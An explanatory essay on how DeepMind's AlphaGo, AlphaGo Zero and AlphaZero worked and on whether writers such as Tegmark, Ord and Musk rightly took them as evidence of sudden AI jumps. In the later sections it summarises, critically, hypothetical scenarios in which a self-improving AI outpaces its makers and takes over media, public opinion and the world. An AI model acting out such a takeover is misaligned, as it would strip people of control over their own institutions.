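# AlphaGo and AlphaZero as evidence for sudden jumps in AI

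## How did AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero work, and what did they achieve?

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, developed it. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without studying any human games. A second successor, AlphaZero (2017–2018), used almost the same method to learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go.

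The three programs took computer Go from strong amateur play to a level well above the best professionals in roughly two years. Some writers on the future of AI took that speed as a sign that AI in general might leap past human ability. Whether it is such a sign depends a good deal on how the programs learned and what their learning required.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Strong players hold dan ranks, which have separate scales for amateurs and professionals. The top professional rank is 9 dan.

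### Why chess methods failed at Go

A chess program picks its move by tree search, looking ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. If each position offers about b legal moves and a game lasts about d turns, there are roughly b^d possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, which makes about 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go. No computer can search all the games in either case, so the size of Go can't be the whole reason it was harder for computers than chess.

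Chess programs stop the search partway and score the position with a formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula in Stockfish, the open-source program that won a leading computer chess championship in 2016. The formula adds up weighted features of the position, including the pieces left on the board, their mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Alpha–beta search then skips any line of play that one side could avoid by choosing a better move earlier. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had much the same design.

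Nobody found a formula like that for Go. Counting stones doesn't help much, because a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, and that may depend on a fight forty moves later or on stones at the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful hand-written rules for judging positions.

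In 2006, Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which partly removed the need to score positions with a formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins. As the results come in, it plays more rollouts from the moves that have done well. The best programs before AlphaGo combined this method with move preferences learned from expert games, and they played like strong amateurs.

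### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a board position, so the search can skip most of the roughly 250 options. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't always have to play the game to the end. DeepMind trained these networks in three stages.

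In the first stage, the team trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games not used in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The team also trained a much cruder network for rollouts, which matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for the policy network.

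The second stage trained the network to win games rather than predict human moves. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outcomes instead of showing it correct answers. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't overfit to one opponent. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which was running 100,000 simulations per move.

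The team trained the value network last. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same final result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each, which made the two errors almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

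During a match, AlphaGo put the pieces together in a search that repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, walk down the tree of moves examined so far. At each point choose the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far.
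2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, use the policy network to attach probabilities to the moves available there.
3. Evaluate that position twice, once with the value network and once by a fast rollout to the end of the game, and average the two.
4. Send the result back up the path and update Q and N for every move along it.

The bonus starts out large for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search gradually shifts from moves that look plausible to moves that have worked. At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the most-visited move.

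In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaGo that combined the value network with rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. The search also still relied on human knowledge, since it worked better with the network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

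AlphaGo first played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, and won all five formal games between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan Hui won two of five faster informal games, so the margin was smaller than the 5–0 score suggests. Even so, experts had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away.

Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much harder test. Before the match in Seoul, DeepMind enlarged the networks and retrained the value network on AlphaGo's own fast games, repeating the process several times. AlphaGo won 4–1 in March 2016. The second game is the best remembered. AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's researchers said afterwards that the policy network had given a human about a one in ten thousand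 chance of playing there. The search could still choose the move because, in the four steps above, a low P only makes a move's initial bonus small. If the few simulations that try the move return good results, its high Q outweighs the small bonus and the search visits it more often.

Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move. Taylor (2016) reported in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, an essay on machine learning, that Go fans quickly named it the Touch of God. Taylor thought it was probably by then the most talked-about move in the history of the game.

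A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, appeared online in January 2017 and won all 60 of its games against top professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Master already used the network design and training algorithm that DeepMind published that autumn as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept the rollouts and some handcrafted inputs.

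### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It started with random weights, so it played random moves at first. Its only inputs were the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. A single network produced both the move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The search used that estimate, without rollouts, to evaluate positions.

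The training loop runs like this:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. Some random noise ensures that the search may try any legal move.
2. When a game ends, the rules settle who won. Every position in the game gets the label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
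3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

Step 3 minimises a single quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong guesses about the winner. The second, summed over the moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third discourages large weights θ, which helps prevent memorisation.

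The network improves by learning to copy the output of its own 1,600-step look-ahead search, which usually contains much stronger moves than the network's first guess. After training, it can produce those moves without searching, so the next search starts from a better guess and looks further ahead. Game results keep the training tied to actual wins and losses, because they are determined by the rules of Go and not by the network's own evaluations.

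DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. The second run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Zero learned quickly and smoothly, without the collapses that earlier work on self-play had led people to expect. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups live or die. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders late, although human beginners meet these zigzag chases across the board in their first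 lessons.

To test how much the human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on them. It predicted professionals' moves better (54.3% correct, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days) and was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. So human data helped early on but, at least in this setup, limited how strong the player became.

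### What the ratings mean

DeepMind reported the strength of its programs as Elo ratings, a scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. A rating means nothing by itself. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's rating minus B's. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 200 points gives about 76%, and a gap of 400 gives about 91%. (The two *Nature* papers print this formula with e in place of 10. That must be a slip or a shorthand, because with e a 200-point gap would give only 62%, and the 2017 paper itself equates 200 points with 75%.)

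The published Elo ratings are 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui, 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days. Under the standard Elo formula, the 327-point gap between the last two predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87 games in 100 against Master. It won 89, which is within the three or four games that luck alone could shift the result. This is a fairly demanding check of the ratings, because they came from games at five seconds per move, while the match allowed each side two hours.

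The ratings are less reliable as a measure of distance from humans. Programs that mostly play each other can end up with inflated ratings, and Silver and colleagues said that AlphaGo's would have been unrealistically high without a correction. They included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol results to tie the scale to human play, but those were only a handful of games, all against the two earliest versions. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is therefore a much better guide to how it would do against Master than against a professional, although Master's 60–0 record against professionals leaves little doubt that AlphaGo Zero would win.

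In the same tournament, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 when it played its first choice with no look-ahead, a little below the full program that beat Fan Hui. Adding search raised the rating by more than 2,100 points. DeepMind also tested network design by training four networks on identical data. Using residual blocks, a newer type of layer from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

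### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some assumptions specific to Go. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in a preprint in December 2017 and in *Science* a year later, removed most of them. Go games under these rules end in a win or a loss, but chess games often end in draws, so AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight for training. AlphaZero didn't do this, because chess pawns move in only one direction. It also dropped the 400-game trial and continually updated a single network. DeepMind used the same network architecture and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

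AlphaZero played against the best specialised programs available. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish in chess. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which was much weaker than the version trained for 40 days. AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips.

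AlphaZero won far more chess games than it lost against Stockfish, but its lead on the Elo scale was modest. With draws counted as half a point, it scored 57%, which corresponds to a gap of only about 50 points. This probably understates the difference, because draws are so common in top-level chess that they compress ratings. AlphaZero also examined only about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

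The AlphaZero preprint and the final *Science* paper give different numbers, which people often quote interchangeably. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Chess programmers criticised the match conditions, which included a fixed minute per move. The *Science* paper used longer games and ten times as many of them, and added matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of opening moves. AlphaZero won those too. In Go, AlphaZero overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol after 8 hours according to the preprint, and after 30 hours according to the final paper.

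| Date | Program | Opponent | Result | Published Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo (Fan version) | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Lee version) | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 3,739 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 4,858 |
| October 2017 (paper) | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo (Lee version) | 100–0 | Graph only |
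| October 2017 (paper) | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 5,185 |
| December 2017 (preprint) | AlphaZero | Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | Graph only |
| | | Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Graph only |
| | | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days (Go) | 60–40 | Graph only |
| December 2018 (*Science*) | AlphaZero | Stockfish (chess) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Graph only |
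| | | Elmo (shogi) | 91.2% wins | Graph only |
| | | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days (Go) | 61% wins | Graph only |

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network from scratch for each game, so the network that beat Stockfish couldn't play Go.

AlphaZero had no knowledge of the games beyond the rules, as both AlphaZero papers say, but the rules supplied a great deal. The search used them to work out exactly which position would follow any sequence of moves. This gave the program a perfect simulator, in which it could play millions of games at no risk. The rules also determined when a game was over and who had won, so each game ended with a clear and correct score. The other built-in items that Silver and colleagues listed were small: inputs in the shape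 of the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on game length. In chess, shogi and Go, two players also have opposite interests and nothing is hidden from either.

DeepMind relaxed one of these conditions in 2019 with MuZero, which learned its own model of the game and used it to plan. Its rewards still came from the games' scores.

### Terms in the argument about sudden jumps

A discontinuity is a jump on some measure well above its earlier trend. People often express its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If programs had been gaining 50 Elo points a year and a new one scored 500 points above the trend, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Rapid progress doesn't qualify if the trend was already that steep, so whether a jump counts depends on which measure you pick and how far back you draw the trend.

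Takeoff is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond humans. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Because the term refers to AI's abilities in general, the history of Go could at most be a small-scale model of a takeoff.

"Foom" means a very fast takeoff by one small project, whose system pulls away from the rest of the world before anyone else can catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson used the word in a debate that began in 2008. Yudkowsky thought foom was likely and Hanson did not.

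Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the design of AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. Taylor described a version from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who held that once computers can improve their own intelligence, the rate of improvement will accelerate exponentially. AlphaGo Zero's training loop is somewhat similar, since a better network makes for a better search, which in turn trains a better network. But only the network's weights changed from one round to the next. Human engineers at DeepMind and elsewhere had designed the learning algorithm, the architecture and the chips, and the program changed none of them during its 40 days of training.

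## What did books and commentators say the Go results showed?

Between 2016 and 2020, authors, journalists and at least one billionaire drew lessons from DeepMind's Go programs. Most of those lessons come down to four claims:

- The results surprised experts, so experts may fail to see bigger advances coming too.
- Machines cross the human range quickly. (The human range is the span of performance between an ordinary person and the best person at a task.)
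- Centuries of human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary, because a program that started from nothing did better.
- One laboratory can pull so far ahead that nobody else catches up.

Writers often treated four claims about the Go results as one: that they surprised experts, that they broke from the trend, that programs passed quickly through the range of human skill, and that one laboratory was far ahead of its rivals. Any of these could be true without the others. An advance that is exactly on trend will surprise anyone who never looked at the trend, so an expert's surprise is mainly evidence about what that expert expected. A program can pass quickly through the human range while rival groups are only a few months behind. How quickly machines cross the human range and how far one laboratory can get ahead matter most to the question of whether AI in general might take off fast.

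Elon Musk's public remarks come closer than popular books on AI risk to presenting AlphaGo as proof that AI advances in sudden leaps, although this argument is usually attributed to the books.

### Shock and steady progress in *Life 3.0*

In *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2017) lists AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol among the moments when AI astonished him. The others include a 2014 video of a DeepMind program that had taught itself the Atari game Breakout and found a trick its programmers didn't know, and Google's 2016 upgrade of its translation service. The book came out in August 2017, two months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, so it covers only the earlier AlphaGo, which began by learning from human games.

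Tegmark introduces these moments with a phrase from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping AI under human control. Russell told him that many AI researchers had recently had a "holy shit!" moment, on seeing AI do something they hadn't expected for years. Russell's own first such moment came from watching Big Dog, a walking robot, run up a snowy forest slope in 2008 and solve a problem he had struggled with for years. That moment had nothing to do with Go, and Tegmark adds that clever programmers had put huge amounts of work into the robot, so it hadn't taught itself either.

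Tegmark writes that most pundits had expected humans to keep beating computers at Go for another decade. To show how hard it is to foresee AI breakthroughs, he quotes Lee Sedol before and during the match. Based on the program's level of play he had seen, Lee expected to win by "a near landslide". In February 2016 he had heard that the program was getting stronger, but he was still confident. After the first game he said he hadn't expected to lose, and after the third he said he felt powerless.

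These quotations are weak evidence about forecasting. Lee was a Go player judging AlphaGo by its past games, and the program improved before he played it. The version he faced has a published rating 595 Elo points above the version that played Fan Hui, so by the Elo formula it should win about 97 games in 100 against the earlier one. Lee may have been roughly right about the program he had seen, but he couldn't have known how much stronger it would be five months later.

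Tegmark treats the match mostly as evidence about which abilities machines can have. Strong Go players rely on intuition about which positions are good, and AlphaGo's networks gave it a counterpart to that intuition. Tegmark sees creativity in the 37th move of the second game. Traditional Go teaching prefers the third or fourth line from the edge early in the game, but AlphaGo played on the fifth. About fifty moves later, a fight that had started in a distant corner spread across the board and connected with that stone. The match affected Tegmark so much because he had counted intuition and creativity among his own core human traits.

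His boldest inference is that, since Go is one of the great strategy games, AI is ready to challenge or help the best human strategists in investment, politics and war. He recognizes that real strategy involves psychology, chance and missing information, but answers that poker programs have already coped with all three. That answer isn't enough, because poker also has fixed rules and chips that show who is winning. It is much harder to tell who is winning in politics, and nobody can replay a war a million times for practice.

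In the chapter that discusses AlphaGo, Tegmark lists AI advances that shocked him, but he writes that he has seen “fairly steady progress for a long time” (p. 92). He calls it a mistake to see the history of AI as long stagnation with an occasional breakthrough. He says the media report a breakthrough whenever this progress makes some exciting new application possible. He also notes that although his examples came from only two companies, rival groups “often weren't far behind”.

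Steady progress and a shocking result are quite compatible. Suppose a program gains 200 Elo points every year. When it is 400 points below the champion, it wins about one game in eleven. Two years later it wins half its games, and two years after that it wins ten in eleven. It may have been improving at the same rate for decades before, but newspapers will write about the few years in which it goes from losing to winning. (Whether Go programs really followed such a line is a matter for their ratings, not for Tegmark's impressions.)

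Other writers of the time treated the match more coolly than Tegmark did. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas about AI risk, mentions AlphaGo as a recent success but concedes that it might be early to worry. In February 2019 a columnist for the British online magazine UnHerd recalled that when AlphaGo beat the world's best player, people were “surprised but hardly bowled over”. By then, the columnist wrote, most people thought of games as something computers are good at. They had already learned from Deep Blue's chess win in 1997 that a machine can master a game and still be hopeless at nearly everything else.

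OpenAI's recent announcement of GPT-2, a text generator, prompted the column, and GPT-2's writing impressed the columnist more than the Go results had. Even so, the columnist wrote that general AI was “probably still decades” away. The columnist also warned that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but the examples are from physics and engineering. Three years before he built a reactor, Enrico Fermi gave nuclear fission a 10% chance of being possible, and two years before they flew, the Wright brothers thought powered flight was fifty years off.

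### A rising sea with a tipping point

The same columnist borrowed an image from Tegmark, in which human skills form a landscape and AI is a sea slowly rising over it. Chess, arithmetic and Go are already under water, driving and translation are on the shoreline, and science and art stand on higher ground. The column describes GPT-2 as a wave lapping at the part of the landscape marked “writing”. In this image AI progress is gradual, and Go was flooded early because it lay on low ground.

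Tegmark's own version gives the sea a critical level, which the columnist left out. This is the point at which machines become able to design AI. Until then, humans improve the machines and the water rises at the pace people are used to. After that, the machines improve themselves, which Tegmark calls a tipping point. Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued against foom in his debate with Yudkowsky, quotes the passage (p. 54) in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias.

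The book can describe steady progress and also forecast a sudden leap because it expects the leap to come once AI can design AI. The Go results did not show AI doing that.

The book describes the leap itself in two other parts, the first of which is its 19-page opening story. As Hanson retells it, a small team builds a system that specialises in programming AI systems and has it improve itself. Within five hours it has redesigned its software four times and is better than any human at that task. Five hours later it can do half the jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, well enough to earn money. Within three days it reads and writes like a human and makes world-class animated films. Over the following months, with no other team coming close, it takes over the news media, education and public opinion, and finally the world.

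Chapter 4 then treats this as one of several scenarios for an intelligence explosion. Tegmark says the scenarios he has just told share two features: a fast takeoff, lasting days rather than decades, and a single entity in control of the Earth. He calls it a major controversy whether either is likely, and spends the rest of the chapter on alternatives, including slower takeoffs and worlds with several powers. He connects the two features by explaining that competitors have no time to copy the leader's technology if takeoff lasts days, but can catch up if it takes decades.

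Hanson complains that in a 350-page book Tegmark barely argues that any of this is likely. He lists what he takes to be Tegmark's core arguments. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler designs for a thinking machine than the one evolution found. He argues that a team that discovered a way to grow much faster, and kept it secret, could stay ahead. He also says that human societies have coordinated on ever larger scales, that a world with several superintelligent AIs looks unstable, and that people who disagree should admit how little anyone knows. Hanson replies that even if a fast-growing team could stay ahead, that is little evidence that any team will start growing that fast.

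Hanson seems right on this point. Most of the arguments are about what would follow from a sudden leap, and only Tegmark's hunch about simple designs bears on whether one will occur. But Hanson is a little unfair about the tone, since Tegmark says more than once that a fast takeoff is a disputed possibility.

Hanson, who had a long-standing interest in the question, looked for every reason the book gives for a sudden leap and did not include the AlphaGo passage in his list. Instead, he quoted the sentence about steady progress as evidence against Tegmark's forecast.

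Go also fits Tegmark's story poorly. Hanson points out that the fictional system becomes good at new tasks without vast hardware or large collections of examples. DeepMind's programs learned one game at a time, from tens of millions of games, on specialised chips. Hanson thinks people learn more like DeepMind's programs than Tegmark's system, since students mostly acquire particular skills and are bad at applying them to related problems.

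### One laboratory far ahead

Tegmark's story clearly illustrates the idea that one group could leave everyone else behind. People also associate this idea with *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), by the British science journalist Tom Chivers, reissued in paperback as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021). The book describes the rationalists, a community around Yudkowsky's writings that takes the danger of AI very seriously. Its title shortens a line of Yudkowsky's, which says roughly that an AI might destroy people without hating them, because it has another use for their atoms.

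Two detailed reviews from October 2019 describe the case for worrying about AI in Chivers's book, and neither mentions Go. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes Chivers as trying to work out how seriously to take the danger, how much time is left, and whether the past decade's advances in machine learning change the picture. Aaronson writes that progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning had moved him towards thinking that human-level AI in our lifetimes was a real possibility. His view concerns when human-level AI might arrive, and is compatible with a slow takeoff.

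The other review appeared on the blog Bayesian Investor and, as *Book review*, on the discussion site LessWrong. The reviewer thought that Chivers covered nearly all the arguments a general reader could follow, except that he gave only “vague hints” about why other AIs couldn't stop a single bad one. The reviewer added that many leading rationalists believe some AI will gain a decisive advantage after crossing a threshold such as human-level intelligence, and that this could happen even without foom. A modest lead might be enough if the advantage is large, or if the winner can lock it in.

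Chivers's book may still discuss AlphaGo, though neither review mentions it. If the book's argument relied heavily on Go, at least one of two such careful reviewers would probably have said so.

The Go scores that most seem to suggest one laboratory was far ahead are AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and its 89–11 against Master. Both opponents were DeepMind programs, so the scores show how fast DeepMind improved on its own work. They don't directly show how many months a rival would have needed to catch up. Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to argue for something like foom, and Hanson disputed the argument, but it is hard to find a popular text that concluded from Go that one laboratory was far ahead.

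### Hours against decades

*The Precipice* (2020), a study of risks that could end humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, has the strongest passage on speed of any of the books. Nautilus published an excerpt as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord writes that the ability of neural networks to learn games is perhaps the most important sign of things to come. He says chess programs improved steadily from amateur play in 1957 to superhuman play in 1997, and needed a vast amount of human chess knowledge to do so. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch and passed the best humans and programs in less time than a professional takes to play two games. The same algorithm then learned Go and far surpassed any human within eight hours.

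The facts are mostly right. The eight hours are the preprint's figure, and the 30 hours of the final paper are still very fast.

The comparison is flawed because people spent the forty years inventing and refining strong chess programs, while the few hours were only the time a finished algorithm took to run. Researchers had worked on Go programs for decades before AlphaGo, and DeepMind had spent several years on AlphaZero's predecessors before training it.

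Other chess programs had crossed the human range long before AlphaZero. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the research group AI Impacts estimates that the crossing took about 49 years, even longer than Ord's estimate. Like Ord, the group starts in 1957, with the first complete chess program. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2,902, above the highest human rating of 2,851. It doesn't use 1997 as the endpoint because Deep Blue's win over Kasparov doesn't show that the machine had the higher rating. The chess half of Ord's example is evidence against any claim that machines tend to cross the human range quickly.

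Counting practice in hours also makes AlphaZero sound like a faster learner than it was. Lucien Crowder, a tournament player, made this point in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2018). He marvelled that AlphaZero beat Stockfish four hours after learning the rules, but granted that it had played itself 44 million times. That is the total for the full nine-hour training run, so it had played fewer games after four hours. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

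Part of Ord's contrast still holds, because once DeepMind had the algorithm, adding another board game took hours of computing instead of decades of programming. Ord himself calls generality the most impressive feature of modern AI, and he cites a 2015 program that learned dozens of different Atari games from the score and the pixels on the screen. Tegmark had also valued that work because its learning method was general. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview about his book, he linked a simulated figure that had taught itself to walk to the wins at Go, and then to chess.

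Ord writes that progress "may come very suddenly", through unpredictable research breakthroughs or the rapid scaling-up of the first intelligent systems, either by running them on thousands of times as much hardware or by letting them improve themselves. He doesn't cite AlphaZero for this. He also reports that the people who counsel caution agree that human-level AI is decades away. On average, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. He cites Russell for the argument that advanced AI with the wrong values could be dangerous, which 70% of those surveyed accepted. That argument would hold whether takeoff was slow or fast.

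### Starting from nothing

Ord also claims that AlphaZero took a few hours to rediscover strategic knowledge that humans had taken centuries to find. He backs this up with a remark by Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, that after thousands of years of improving their tactics, humans had learned from computers that they were “completely wrong”.

Although the quotation suits a story about learning without human help, Ke Jie had already said similar things about programs that learned from human games. *Life 3.0*, which went to press before AlphaGo Zero was made public, quotes him as saying that humanity had played Go for thousands of years and hadn't “even scratched the surface”. Players therefore had reason to doubt their traditions before any program learned without them. Ke Jie was hopeful, and expected humans and computers together to find the truth of the game.

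"Completely wrong" is also too harsh a description of human Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the professionals' standard corner sequences without human knowledge, which would have been unlikely if that knowledge were worthless. It is fairer to say that people had discovered much of what there was to know about Go but had missed some important things, and that a program with enough practice games could manage without their help.

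Careful reporters also tended to limit the claim to games with fixed rules. Scientific American, covering AlphaZero's final paper, quoted the lead researcher, who was excited that the program learns these games entirely without human knowledge. The magazine described the advance as an algorithm that could probably master many or most board games "with fixed rules". AlphaZero did have human knowledge in the form of those rules, and few problems outside games come with rules as complete.

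### Musk and the press

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, came closest to the usual account when he answered questions at the South by Southwest festival in Austin on 11 March 2018. An audience member asked why AI experts worried less than he did, and MedCity News printed his answer at length in *Elon Musk*. He said the experts think they know more than they do, and that AI is improving exponentially. As an example, he said AlphaGo had gone in “maybe six to nine months” from losing to a reasonably good player to beating the European champion, then Lee Sedol, then the world champion, and that AlphaZero had then learned simply by playing itself. He added that “nobody expected that rate of improvement.”

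The run of wins he described, from Fan Hui to Ke Jie, took 19 months, longer than he said. He also said that AlphaZero could play basically any game if you gave it the rules. DeepMind had shown this only for three two-player board games with no hidden information, and the method as published wouldn't work for poker.

Musk's argument relied mostly on how much the Go results had surprised experts. Inverse reported him as saying that no expert had predicted such fast improvement, and International Business Times quoted him telling people to look at Go and saying that the doubting experts' “batting average is quite weak”. According to the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had made a similar point in 2016, when he said that experts had thought a win over a top professional was ten years away.

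If experts underestimated the pace of progress in Go, that is a reason to trust them a little less when they say that general AI is far off. But one missed forecast doesn't show which way the next one will miss, or by how much. At the same session, Musk said that self-driving cars were improving at a similar rate, and that by the end of 2019 they would handle essentially all kinds of driving and be at least twice as safe as a person. He had conceded earlier that others often found his timelines optimistic. No car came near that standard by the end of 2019, so the pace of progress in Go did not carry over to driving.

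Musk generalized from board games to AI as a whole, a step that is easy to miss in these reports because he also insisted on the difference between them. Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, quoted him as saying that narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, “is not a species-level risk”. Musk said it would eliminate jobs and improve weapons, but that the danger to the whole species would come from digital superintelligence. Eight days earlier, Fortune (2018) had listed AlphaGo as narrow AI, alongside Tesla's Autopilot. By that division, the Go results involve the kind of AI that Musk said wouldn't threaten humanity, and he needed some reason to think that progress toward superintelligence would be as fast.

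*Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), an article in the festival's magazine, posed this step as a question, asking what would happen if machine learning were applied to general problem solving instead of board games or driving. Rob Preliasco then described a system that surpasses us, improves itself and becomes something we couldn't have imagined. This is recursive self-improvement, none of which happened in Go. In the same article, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto argued that every competitor has a reason to race because advanced AI would give big advantages to whoever gets it right. Her argument concerns military and economic payoffs and doesn't depend on AlphaGo's win.

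Some press commentary went further than Musk. In December 2017 UnHerd ran AlphaGo Zero in a series on under-reported stories, and called it hugely more significant than the win over Lee Sedol. The writer gave the 100–0 score correctly, then wrote that four hours after taking up chess the program had beaten a grandmaster with tactics never seen before. The program that played chess was AlphaZero, and its opponent was Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any grandmaster. The error made a win over another program look like a leap past human ability in four hours. The article ends by describing computers whose rapid, independent learning is beyond our comprehension “and to some degree our control”. Some of AlphaGo Zero's moves puzzled professionals, but it acted independently only in choosing Go moves.

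### Who made which claim

The table separates what each writer drew from Go from what they said about future AI on other grounds.

| Writer | Experts surprised | Human range crossed quickly | Human knowledge unnecessary | One laboratory far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, chapter 3 | Yes: most Go pundits expected another decade | No general claim; sees “fairly steady progress” | No; the book predates AlphaGo Zero | No; rivals often close behind |
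| Tegmark, opening story and chapter 4 | Not discussed | Yes, as a scenario for general AI, without using Go | Not discussed | Yes, as a scenario, without using Go |
| Russell, as told to Tegmark | Yes, but his first example is a walking robot | No | No | No |
| Chivers, as his reviewers describe the book | Not from Go | Not from Go | Not from Go | Yes, with few reasons and not from Go |
| UnHerd, February 2019 | Mildly | No; the sea rises gradually | Partly: AlphaGo “largely taught itself” | No |
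| Ord, in Nautilus | Go players, yes | Yes: hours against decades | Yes | No |
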